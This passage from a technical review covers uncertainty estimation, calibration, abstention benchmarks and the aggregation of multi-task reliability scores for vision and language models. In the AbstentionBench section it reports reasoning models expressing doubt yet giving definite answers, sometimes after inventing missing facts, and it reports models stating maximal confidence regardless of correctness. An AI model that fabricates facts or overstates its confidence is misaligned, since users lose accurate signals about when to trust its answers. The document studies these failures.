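A test on frozen features is direct evidence for someone who will also keep the backbone frozen and add a similar head. For a model that engineers will fine-tune, it shows how much a simple classifier can extract from the pretrained features. It can't show how reliable the finished model will be, because fine-tuning changes the features as well as the head.

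In the Plex results, ImageNet-21K was the better pretraining set for few-shot probes, but JFT was better after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet. The two tests differed in both the number of labels and the number of trainable weights, so the results don't prove that freezing was responsible for the reversal. They do show that relying on a few-shot probe can lead to choosing the wrong backbone for fine-tuning on a large dataset.

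Nobody has established whether the satellite backbones would remain overconfident after fine-tuning. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark of real changes in region, sensor and date, where the choice of fine-tuning strategy hardly affected accuracy on shifted data. They infer from this that fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the problem, but EarthShift did not measure calibration. Their own Gaussian-process result also casts doubt on this inference, since changing only the head halved the error under severe cloud.

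A builder who wants to use probes to screen backbones for fine-tuning can test the method by probing and fine-tuning a sample of backbones with the same labels, then comparing the two rankings separately for accuracy, log loss and calibration under shift. Probes are a reasonable filter only for the measures on which the rankings agree. The sample needs to be fairly large, because Lehmann and colleagues found wide margins of error on each rank correlation even with 16 backbones.

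## Applying the tests to models that generate text

A classifier picks one of K labels, and the evaluator compares it with the correct label. T5-Plex generated its answers as tokens but chose them from fixed labels for chatbot requests, so the same tests still worked. These tests stop working when a model answers in free text. Many wordings of an answer can be correct, so the probability of one wording is not the probability of being right. A judge, often another language model, has to check the answers. Commercial providers often return only the text, without the probabilities.

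To test models that generate text, a suite needs a source of confidence scores and a way to judge whether each answer is correct. It can then calculate calibration error, AUROC and the other metrics as before.

### Three sources of confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model writes one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token, so the probability of a whole answer y with L tokens is a product:

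P(y|x) = Π_l P(y_l | y_1, …, y_{l−1}, x)

The probability of a generated answer is the product of its token probabilities. If a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns 0.45 to "Canberra", 0.35 to "The capital is Canberra" and 0.20 to "Sydney", its most likely answer has a probability of only 0.45, although the two wordings of Canberra total 0.80. The product also shrinks with length. Five tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.77, while fifty give 0.08. Evaluators can avoid this length effect by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities or entropies.

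Evaluators can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage along with its answer, as in "Canberra, 90%". They don't need access to token probabilities to do this, but the percentage is itself generated text and may not match the model's accuracy. In a variant called P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and uses the probability of the token for "true" as the confidence.

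The third source is agreement among sampled answers. The evaluator asks the same question ten times with some randomness switched on. If eight answers name Canberra in various wordings and two name Sydney, the model is fairly sure. Semantic entropy turns this into a score by grouping the answers by meaning:

SE = −Σ_k p(C_k) ln p(C_k)

Here p(C_k) is the share of answers in group k, or their share of the total probability if the evaluator can see the probabilities. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second model checks. In the example, the entropy is 0.50. Without the grouping, ten different wordings would give ln 10, or 2.3, and the model would look very unsure. As with ensembles, this method can't detect a mistake that all the answers share. If all ten answers are "Sydney", the entropy is zero even though they are wrong.

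### Rejecting short and long answers

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), known as HELM, included calibration and robustness among the general metrics of a broad language suite. Each run combines a scenario (the task), a model with a way of adapting it, and one or more metrics. The full suite has 42 scenarios, according to *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks* (2025), which used a smaller version with ten scenarios, ranging from medical questions to translation. Calibration error means something different for question answering than for summarization, both of which are in HELM, because a multiple-choice answer has a probability and is either right or wrong, while a summary has thousands of acceptable wordings and can be partly right.

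One way around this is to ask only whether uncertainty ranks good outputs above bad ones. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared almost 30 uncertainty methods in this way on four question-answering datasets, two translation datasets and one of news summaries. Their metric, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), starts from the rejection curve used to test deferral, with average output quality in place of accuracy:

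PRR = (AUC_method − AUC_random) / (AUC_oracle − AUC_random)

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time. Random rejection gives an area of 0.70, and an oracle that rejects all the wrong answers first gets 0.95. A method with an area of 0.85 has a PRR of 0.15/0.25, or 0.6. Random scores give a PRR of 0, and a negative PRR means the method tends to reject the better outputs. Dividing by the oracle's gain over random rejection makes models of different accuracy easier to compare than the raw area does, but the ratio is still sensitive to a few very confident errors, as the area is.

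The table shows part of the results for two models with 7 and 12 billion weights, pooled over all seven datasets and grouped by the length of the output in characters. DegMat measures how similar the sampled answers are to one another.

| Method | 1–2 | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Average token entropy | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
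| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| DegMat | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

For very short answers, the plain probability does best and needs no extra computation. Vashurin and colleagues complain that many studies leave this baseline out. For longer answers, agreement among samples is much more informative. However, the shortest outputs probably come from multiple-choice questions and the longest from other datasets, so the table alone can't show that length causes the difference.

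Mahalanobis distance, one of the best scores for detecting unknown image classes, had a negative PRR in six of the seven length groups. It measures how unusual an input is, but a model can easily get a familiar kind of question wrong.

For models treated as closed services, including GPT-4o-mini, the best source of confidence depended on the dataset. The percentages the models stated worked better on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, while agreement among sampled answers worked better on two sets of free-form questions. A suite with only one of these formats would have led users to choose the wrong method for the other.

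### Estimators for questions about images

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, ran a similar comparison on twelve open models that take an image and a question. The models come from the InternVL and QwenVL families and have 2 to 72 billion weights. The team took questions from five benchmarks and ran one benchmark twice, asking for concise answers and then for complete ones. The table gives the average AUROC for ranking wrong answers above right ones, and the number of passes through the model for each question, counting the answer itself.

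| Method | Cost | Short answers | One sentence | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

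Kernel language entropy replaces the groups in semantic entropy with graded similarities between answers. It had the best overall AUROC, but token entropy nearly matched it on short answers with much less computation.

Token entropy worked only at the higher temperature. Engineers often generate answers at a low temperature to make them less random, but this also removes most of the information in the entropy. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 1, with an entropy of 0.58. At a temperature of 0.1, the first token has a probability of 0.99995 and the entropy is 0.0005. Seifi and colleagues therefore generated each answer at 0.1 and made a second pass at 1 only to measure uncertainty.

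The stated percentages were poor because they hardly varied. Of those that a program could read, 80.7% were the maximum, whether or not the answer was right. Of all responses, 9.6% contained no readable number. P(True) gets more information from the same self-assessment because it uses a probability that varies continuously.

The AUROC of P(True) also rose with model size, from 0.66 for the 2-billion-parameter models to 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more, while that of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. The effect of size may partly explain the negative scores in the LM-Polygraph comparison, which used small models. Those models also had no instruction tuning, so they had little training in answering questions about their own answers.

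The study also measured how many questions a model could answer if users accepted an error rate of 20%. With accuracy a and an accepted error rate r, a perfect ranking would let the model answer a share a/(1 − r) of the questions, because it could answer every question it gets right and add wrong answers until they made up a share r of the total. On short answers, average accuracy was 62%, so the limit was 78%, and the best method reached 51%. On long answers, the limit was 70% and the best method reached 36%. Recalibration couldn't close this gap, since it leaves the order of the answers nearly unchanged. After recalibration, every method had an ECE of 0.11 to 0.13, and so did a constant forecast of the average error rate. As with the toxic comments, ECE therefore didn't distinguish useful methods from useless ones, while the Brier score gave much the same ranking of methods as AUROC.

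Seifi and colleagues then combined methods, using token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones, and flagging any question on which the model outputs "UNKNOWN" when a further prompt allows it to. The combination takes three passes and raised the average AUROC to 0.79, compared with 0.74 for kernel language entropy. They derived it from results on the same benchmarks they tested it on, so it needs checking on new ones. On its own, the abstention prompt was a weak ranking method (0.60), but it caught mistakes that the numerical scores had missed.

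### Telling a bad photo from a bad question

If a model is unsure because a photo is blurred, the user should take another one, but if the question is vague, a new photo won't help. *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark around this distinction from VizWiz, a collection of photographs that blind people took and asked questions about. Each question has ten answers from volunteers or paid workers online, with notes on why the answers disagree. The team selected 150 clean items, 150 with a poor image, 150 with a poor question and 122 where the image and question don't fit together. An example of the last kind would be asking "What colour is the shirt?" about a photo of three shirts.

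The main test is whether an uncertainty score ranks the items in each problem group above the clean ones. The table shows AUROCs for an older open model and for Gemini 3.8 Flash, a 2026 Google model that does not expose its token probabilities.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B: image | Question | Both | Gemini 3.8 Flash: image | Question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
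| Similarity of wording | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | – | – | – |
| BICR, a trained detector | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.54 | – | – | – |

The margins of error are 0.04 to 0.07, so most differences between methods are too small to be meaningful. The methods were more consistently weak on mismatched items, which were the hardest group for eight of the nine models tested. BICR, which trains a small classifier on the model's internal states, did well on poor images and questions but was little better than guessing on mismatches. These scores measure how well a method separates each kind of problem item from clean items. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a method can identify the kind of problem for the user.

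Answer length, a much cruder signal, did almost as well, and sometimes better. On poor images, length alone had an AUROC of 0.87 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.78 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 0.77 and 0.67 for semantic entropy. This is probably because these models often decline to answer when the photo is bad, and a refusal is longer than a one-word answer such as "blue". The next table gives the results for poor images. The third column shows the best agreement-based score after the team removed the effect of length.

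| Model | Length alone | Best score, length removed | Refusals, poor images | Refusals, clean items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 71% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.76 | 0.73 | 51% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 | 0.51 | 46% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 24% | 0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 8% | 1% |

Users can already see when a model refuses, so an uncertainty score that only detects refusals adds nothing. A useful score has to work on the questions the model answers. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best score performed close to chance after the effect of response length was removed. Much more remained for the scores to detect with InternVL3.5, which rarely refused. A suite should report length as a baseline and give separate results for answered questions.

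Wang and colleagues also damaged clean inputs in 15 ways, seven for images, five for questions and three for the two combined. They define the uncertainty reflection rate as the share of inputs on which the score rises after the damage. They compare it with a noise level, which is the rate they get by resampling answers to the same clean input. The rate exceeded the noise level in 117 of 168 settings for images, 61 of 120 for questions and only 16 of 40 for combinations. The last figure may be too low because GPT-4o wrote the ambiguous questions and nobody checked that they were ambiguous. When the team edited questions about computer-generated scenes so that several objects definitely fit the description, the rate rose clearly on both models they tried.

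A rise in uncertainty is useful mainly if it occurs on the questions a model gets wrong. The team tested this on the computer-generated scenes, using questions that a model answered correctly before the images were damaged. The correlation between the rise in uncertainty and a new mistake was significantly positive in only 693 of 1,902 settings. The rise ranked new mistakes above other cases with a median AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.69 for the uncertainty after the damage alone. The better measure doesn't require the clean image, which most systems don't have.

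### Questions that have no answer

Refusing to read a blurred label is one form of abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models decline questions that nobody could answer properly. The team reviewed 82 existing datasets, kept those where abstaining is sometimes the right response, and added altered versions of three mathematics and science benchmarks. The final benchmark has 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It covers six kinds of problem, illustrated here with invented examples.

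| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Unknown answer | How many fish lived in the Atlantic in 1500? |
| False premise | When did Mozart tour Australia? |
| Outdated knowledge | Who holds the marathon record today? |
| Subjective question | Is Rome nicer than Paris? |
| Missing context | How many apples are left? |
| Unclear intent | When did the king die? |

For the altered benchmarks, the team deleted everything before the final question. "Anna had 12 apples and ate 5. How many are left?" becomes "How many are left?" The original questions stay in the set, so a model that declined to answer anything would be wrong about half the set.

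Abstention here includes saying "I don't know", pointing out a false assumption, and answering only the part of a question that has an answer. The main metric is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and 5 of 100 answerable ones, its recall is 60%. Its precision, the share of its abstentions that are appropriate, is 60/65, or 92%. A model that never answers would have perfect recall, but Kirichenko and colleagues found that precision was generally high.

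Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a medical dataset. Going from 8 to 405 billion weights in the Llama 3.1 family made almost no difference on average. Nor did accuracy guarantee abstention. More accurate models were better at noticing missing context in school mathematics, but worse at abstaining on questions whose answers had changed since their training. (A model that can search the web could answer many of those, so a suite should count them as unanswerable only for models without search.)

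The most surprising result is that reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering, abstained less than the ordinary models from which they were made. The team tested two, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B. Abstention fell by an average of 24%, and it fell even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. Letting s1.1 reason for longer, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens, improved its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

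Both models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing facts. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem can be solved but fail to abstain when it can't. The weakness therefore seems to be at least partly a failure to act on doubt, which should be easier to fix than an inability to recognize that a problem can't be solved.

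Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the reward used in reasoning training discourages abstention. This training often rewards only answers that a program can verify. If every training question has an answer, a guess with a 10% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.1, while "I don't know" gets 0. Tests on Tülu 3, an open model with a saved checkpoint after each stage of training, fit this explanation. Abstention mostly improved during training on example answers and human preferences, except on questions with missing context, and then dropped after training with verifiable rewards.

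A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall without much loss of precision. Wang and colleagues found that asking four image models for short answers had the opposite effect, cutting refusal rates on poor images from 27–71% to 11–43%. Abstention rates therefore depend on the prompt as well as the model, so a suite has to fix and publish its prompt.

None of the models in AbstentionBench is newer than early 2025, so its scores don't describe current systems. VLM-UQBench reports more recent refusal rates, but they are mixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash declined about half of the questions about poor photos and hardly any about clean ones, which is encouraging, but Qwen3.8-27B declined only a quarter of the questions about poor photos. Those questions concern visible damage to a photo, and a model that notices blur may still accept a false premise.

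### Rewarding honest percentages

If the reward causes overconfidence, engineers can change the reward. A method called RLCR asks the model for a confidence c with each answer and pays

reward = a − (c − a)²

where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model with a 10% chance of being right now earns most by stating 10%, which gives 0.01 on average. Stating 90% gives −0.63. The penalty is the Brier score for a single confidence.

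Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) argue in *VL-Calibration* that a single confidence score is not enough for a model that looks at images, because the model may misread the image or reason badly about an image it has read correctly. Their model first describes the image and states a visual confidence v, then reasons and states a reasoning confidence r. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean, 2vr/(v + r). If v = 0.9 and r = 0.3, the overall confidence is 0.45, which is closer to the lower score than the ordinary average of 0.6 is.

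Training needs a target for v, but nobody has labelled whether each description is right. The method estimates the target by hiding 80% of the image and measuring how much the model's token probabilities change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the image. The method combines this change with the entropy of the tokens, since a model can depend on the image and still give similar probabilities to two readings of it.

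The team trained on 12,000 problems and tested on 13 benchmarks, mostly in visual mathematics and science. The table gives averages for two sizes of Qwen3-VL. "Best rival" is the strongest of the other methods the team reran.

| Model | Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | Before training | 51.6% | 0.524 | 42.1% |
| 4 billion weights | Best rival | 70.4% | 0.694 | 16.7% |
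| 4 billion weights | VL-Calibration | 72.7% | 0.763 | 9.8% |
| 8 billion weights | Before training | 61.0% | 0.553 | 40.1% |
| 8 billion weights | Best rival | 73.1% | 0.670 | 17.1% |
| 8 billion weights | VL-Calibration | 76.1% | 0.764 | 7.1% |

(The paper's text gives the untrained 8-billion model an ECE of 20.4%, but the 13 results in its table average 40.1%.)

Part of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy. If the untrained 4-billion-parameter model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 94%. Raising accuracy to 72.7% without changing confidence would then have halved ECE, to about 21%. The comparison with the best rival, which had similar accuracy, is therefore a better test of calibration than the comparison with the untrained model.

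When the team split the confidence into two numbers but kept RLCR's reward, ECE fell only from 16.7% to 16.4%. Adding the visual target lowered it to 12.1%, and heavier penalties for poorly grounded words in wrong answers lowered it to 9.8%. The team also deleted the images from a set of mathematics problems, making the problems unanswerable. Average confidence on these problems was 70% for the untrained model, 53% with RLCR and 22% with VL-Calibration.

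A related method trains a model to be less confident when image quality is lower. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, show the model a clean and a damaged copy of the same picture and penalize it unless it is less confident on the damaged one. They add a second penalty when a wrong answer to a question gets nearly as much confidence as a right one, or more. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an average ECE of 28.4% when trained with both penalties, compared with 33.0% with ordinary reinforcement learning.

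Those results are still poor in absolute terms. The trained models had Brier scores between 0.30 and 0.32, worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving 50% confidence. The benchmarks may also be unsuitable for this test. Severe damage to the pictures lowered the accuracy of the ordinary Qwen2.5-VL-7B only from 63.0% to 61.8%, which suggests that many questions don't depend on fine detail. If damage hardly affects the answers, there is little reason for confidence to fall. A better test would keep only the questions on which damage changes accuracy.

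### When the judge is wrong

These comparisons depend on labels marking which answers are right, and in most of the free-text tests a model supplies them. If that model mislabels an answer, every confidence method is scored against the same wrong label.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and a judge labels both right and wrong answers correctly 88% of the time. The judge accepts 616 of the right answers and 36 of the wrong ones, so measured accuracy is 65.2% instead of 70%. Perfectly calibrated confidence would also look too high. The judge accepts only about 80% of answers that have a 90% chance of being right (0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12), so recalibrating on these labels would make the model's probabilities less accurate.

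AUROC suffers too. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the confidence score except through correctness,

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

where e₁ is the share of accepted answers that are really wrong and e₂ the share of rejected answers that are really right. In the example these are 5.5% and 24.1%, so a true AUROC of 0.90 appears as 0.78 and a perfect method can't exceed 0.85. The order of the methods survives, but the gaps between them shrink, and a real difference may disappear into the noise.

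Systematic errors in judging answers can also change how methods rank. If a judge tends to reject long answers, any score that rises with length will look better than it is. In the translation tests by Vashurin and colleagues, the winner depended on the quality metric. There was no clear winner with COMET, a metric made for translation. With AlignScore, a model that checks whether two texts agree in meaning, the clear winners were methods that compare sampled answers using a model that detects whether one text implies another. AlignScore and these methods rely on similar judgements, so they may make the same mistakes. Older metrics that count matching words aren't a safe alternative, because they can miss a single "not" that reverses the meaning.

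Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of a judge when one label is common. Vashurin and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels for individual claims in generated biographies with human labels. They matched on 98% of the English claims and 89% of the Russian ones. But only 15.6% of the Russian claims were false, so a judge that labeled every claim true would have been right 84% of the time.

AbstentionBench's judge, Llama 3.1 8B, is 88% accurate at recognizing abstention. Its mistakes can't be spread evenly across datasets, because if it mistook 12% of ordinary answers for abstentions everywhere, no dataset could have a measured recall near zero, as MediQ does. Kirichenko and colleagues checked the judge on answers from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model. If the judge is worse at recognizing abstention in reasoning models' answers, it could account for part of the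 24% drop. A human check of a few hundred answers from each kind of model would settle this.

Such a check also allows a correction. If the judge accepts a share s of right answers and f of wrong ones, then

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − f) / (s − f)

In the example, this gives (0.652 − 0.12)/(0.88 − 0.12), or 70%. Evaluators should estimate s and f separately for each model and for short and long answers, because a correction based on the average would not remove the errors that favour one method over another.

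## Combining the results and comparing models

A suite produces many scores for each model. Plex, for example, has 139 for each vision model and 54 for each language model. Most readers want to know which model to use, so researchers combine the scores into one number or ranking. To do this, they have to decide how much weight to give each property, and that decision can change which model ranks first.

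### Plex's reliability score

Tran and colleagues put every metric on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better, and take the unweighted average. Accuracy and AUROC already fit this scale, and expected calibration error (ECE) becomes 100 − ECE. Log loss has no natural upper limit, so the team uses the log loss of a model that gives every class the same probability. With K classes this is ln K, which gives

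score = 100 × (1 − log loss / ln K)

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so ln K is 6.91. Lowering the log loss by 0.1 therefore raises the log-loss score by 1.4 points, and cutting ECE from 4% to 2% raises the ECE score by 2 points. Either change raises the average over 139 metrics by about 0.01 points.

The same fall in log loss counts for more when there are fewer classes:

| Classes | Highest log loss on the scale | Points for a fall of 0.1 |
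|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.4 |

A forecast can also be worse than equal probabilities. On RETINA's Indian eye scans, the ensemble of older networks had a log loss of 0.92, so its rescaled score would be −33. A suite that uses this scale should state whether it cuts scores off at zero.

### The weights inside an unweighted average

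In an unweighted average of all metrics, a property with many metrics counts for more than a property with few. Plex's nine few-shot datasets, each with four different numbers of labels, make 36 combinations. If each combination had three metrics, they would account for 108 of the 139 metrics.

Tran and colleagues don't give the number of metrics in each area, but readers can work it out from a table in their appendix. The table compares ordinary Vision Transformers with mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers have 32 alternative subnetworks ("experts") and send each image patch to only one or a few of them. The last two rows show ensembles of four separately pretrained models. "Prediction" is the score for robust generalization.

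| Model | Overall | Prediction | Uncertainty | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 85.99 | 91.13 | 92.71 | 84.65 |
| Mixture of experts | 86.76 | 90.52 | 91.97 | 85.75 |
| Four ordinary models | 88.54 | 91.99 | 93.44 | 87.59 |
| Four mixtures of experts | 88.66 | 91.53 | 93.51 | 87.77 |

Suppose that 114 of the metrics measure adaptation, 15 uncertainty and 10 prediction. The ordinary model's overall score would then be

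(114 × 84.65 + 15 × 92.71 + 10 × 91.13) / 139 = 85.99

The same counts reproduce the other three overall scores to two decimal places. Tran and colleagues do not report these counts, which are calculated from rounded numbers, but very different counts would not fit all four rows. Adaptation, which measures how well a model learns from a few labels, therefore seems to make up about 82% of the vision score, with uncertainty making up 11% and prediction 7%.

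These weights decide both comparisons in the table. By the published score, the mixture of experts beats the ordinary model by 0.77 points, and four mixtures beat four ordinary models by 0.12. If the three areas count equally, the order reverses in both cases:

| Comparison | Ordinary | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| One model, equal weights | 89.50 | 89.41 |
| Four models, equal weights | 91.01 | 90.94 |

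If prediction and uncertainty split the remaining weight equally, the single mixture of experts leads only when adaptation is weighted above 38%, and the four mixtures only when it is weighted above 52%. Tran and colleagues conclude that the four mixtures outperform four ordinary models at the same computational cost, and attribute the mixtures' slightly lower prediction score to CIFAR-10. Equal weights are no more correct than the published ones, and gaps under 0.1 points without error bars may be noise. The safer conclusion is that mixtures of experts learn better from few labels, while a single ordinary model predicts and estimates uncertainty better after fine-tuning.

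Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Four ordinary models beat one in all three areas, so they win under any weighting.

Other models can't have an overall score. E³, a less compute-intensive design whose ensemble members share the layers without experts, scored 91.44 for prediction and 92.77 for uncertainty, about the same as four fine-tuned versions of one pretrained model. It exists only in the fine-tuning stage, so it has no adaptation score. Averaging only its available scores would give it an unfair lead, because adaptation scores are the lowest of the three.

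### Model size, data and ensembles

Tran and colleagues report that the overall score rises with model size for both images and text. The text score contains no adaptation metrics, so the hidden weights of the vision score can't explain the text trend. Most individual tests show the same trend, although larger versions of the unextended text model did worse on rare chatbot intents. The claim that larger models in this family are more reliable on average is therefore well supported.

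The evidence on pretraining data is less clear. The large Plex model had a better overall score with JFT than with ImageNet-21K. Yet ImageNet-21K was better on every few-shot measure except calibration, and the few-shot measures seem to dominate the score. If JFT added 2 points to both prediction and uncertainty, that would offset a loss of only 0.44 points in adaptation. Either JFT's advantage in few-shot calibration was large enough to outweigh its other few-shot losses, or the team put this score together differently from the one in the mixture-of-experts table. A list of the 139 metrics would settle the question.

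The comparison of 300 million with 4 billion JFT images is better controlled because it kept the number of training steps equal. The larger set's advantage in ten-example ImageNet accuracy grew from 0.6 points after one million steps to 1.6 after four million. The extra data helped more with longer training, but this result covers only one metric on one dataset.

Larger single models also tended to beat ensembles of four smaller ones. The comparison is reasonably fair, since moving up one size takes about four times as much compute. However, it again depends mostly on adaptation, which accounted for about 2.41 of the 2.55 points that four large models gained over one. Someone who needs good probabilities from a fine-tuned model would need the same comparison on the uncertainty score alone.

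### Average ranks of the extensions

Tran and colleagues also ranked the variants of their models on every metric and averaged the ranks. All the extensions did better than the baseline, and the two combinations that became ViT-Plex and T5-Plex came first. Using ranks avoids the problem of rescaling log loss, but a property with 114 metrics still counts 114 times in the average.

It is also unclear how the ranking handles extensions that engineers add only in fine-tuning. The mixture-of-experts table leaves their adaptation scores blank because a probe on pretrained features can't reflect a later change. The ranking includes these variants alongside the rest "over 139 metrics". If they share the baseline's features, they should tie with it on many of those metrics, and the result then depends on how the code breaks ties.

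The team chose the two Plex combinations by the same average ranks that it then reported as results, which tends to overstate their performance. If ten equally good methods differ only by chance, one will still come first, and its rank will look better than it would on new datasets. Choosing the combination on half of the datasets and reporting its rank on the other half would remove this bias.

### Pretraining loss as a predictor

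If pretraining loss predicted reliability, engineers could choose a backbone before running any downstream tests. Tran and colleagues correlated the training loss of their vision models with the combined scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that the score rises in a perfectly straight line as the loss falls.

| Score | Loss on JFT (pretraining) | Loss on CIFAR-10 | Loss on CIFAR-100 | Loss on ImageNet |
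|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | −0.977 | −0.494 | −0.517 | −0.566 |
| Prediction | −0.973 | −0.909 | −0.965 | −0.957 |
| Uncertainty | −0.762 | 0.173 | −0.271 | 0.038 |
| Adaptation | −0.982 | −0.376 | −0.360 | 0.440 |

They conclude that fitting the pretraining data well is among the most essential ingredients of reliability. But the correlation with the overall score is nearly the same as the one with adaptation, as the hidden weights would produce. The link with uncertainty is much weaker. Based on the squared correlations, differences in pretraining loss account for about 95% of the variation in the overall score but only 58% of the variation in uncertainty. In a separate analysis by metric, the exceptions were ECE and calibration AUROC, the two measures of calibration.

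Even the strong correlations come from a small family of related Vision Transformers. Larger models in this family have a lower loss and also do better on most tests, so loss and reliability would correlate even if loss gave no information beyond model size. Comparing models of the same size would be a better test. With ten independent models, a correlation of −0.762 would have a 95% interval from about −0.25 to −0.94, and related models provide less information. The correlations may also not hold for other backbones. Tran and colleagues found a near-perfect correlation for unknown-class detection, but four equally accurate backbones in a later study differed widely at that task.

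The ImageNet value of 0.440 may be a misprint. The overall score consists mostly of adaptation, so it should not fall as the loss rises while adaptation clearly improves. That would require prediction scores to vary more than five times as much between models as adaptation scores do. With a minus sign, the ImageNet column would look like the two CIFAR columns.

### Three models and three tasks

Suppose that a suite has three tasks and compares three models by accuracy:

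| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 76.7% | 1.33 |
| B | 84% | 76% | 75% | 78.3% | 1.67 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 50% | 63.3% | 3.00 |

B has the higher mean because it wins task 3 by 15 points. A has the better mean rank because it wins two of the three tasks, and ranks don't reflect the size of each win.

Either result can reverse without any change to A or B. If task 3 has two classes and someone replaces half of its labels with random ones, every model's accuracy moves halfway towards 50%. A then scores 55% and B 62.5%. B still scores higher on the task, but A now has the higher mean, 75.0% against 74.2%.

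This noise doesn't affect mean ranks, but adding new models can change them. Suppose a developer submits two nearly identical models that score about 60% on the first two tasks and 65% on the third. On task 3 they place between B and A, so A drops from second place to fourth. A's mean rank becomes 2.00 while B's stays at 1.67, which puts B in the lead.

### Why no ranking rule avoids this

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat a benchmark as an election in which tasks vote and models are the candidates. Arrow's theorem, a result from 1950 about voting, then applies to any benchmark that uses only the order of the models on each task. With at least three models and no restriction on how tasks may rank them, no rule can meet all of these conditions:

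- If every task prefers A to B, so does the final ranking.
- No single task always determines the result.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the tasks order those two, and not on other models.

Mean rank and mean win rate both break the last condition. Mean win rate is the share of comparisons a model wins across all opponents and tasks, and it gives the same order as mean rank when there are no ties. Zhang and Hardt ranked the top 20% of models by accuracy on HELM, the broad language suite. When they added the other 80%, the order among the top models changed.

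They also measured how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree:

diversity = 1 − 12S / (n²(m³ − m))

Here n is the number of tasks, m the number of models, and S the sum of squared differences between each model's total rank and the average total. Diversity is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings look random. In the example with A, B and C, the total ranks are 4, 5 and 9, so S is 14 and diversity is 0.22.

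Across seven benchmarks that average scores, including GLUE, on which Plex was modelled, and 11 that combine ranks, more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive to irrelevant changes. Sensitivity was measured by looking for the largest change in ranking that irrelevant changes could cause, so rankings may shift less in ordinary use. Still, a reliability suite combines calibration, detection and accuracy because models can rank differently on each, so its overall ranking is likely to be sensitive to such changes. Removing tasks until the rest give similar rankings would make the overall ranking stable but defeat the purpose of the suite.

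Combining several metrics on one dataset causes similar problems. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, by accuracy, running time and output length. On world history, the paper added an old Llama-2 model that was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Claude 3 Opus then fell from third place to fifth, behind two models it had outranked, because Llama-2 was faster than Claude but slower than one of those two. The paper found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

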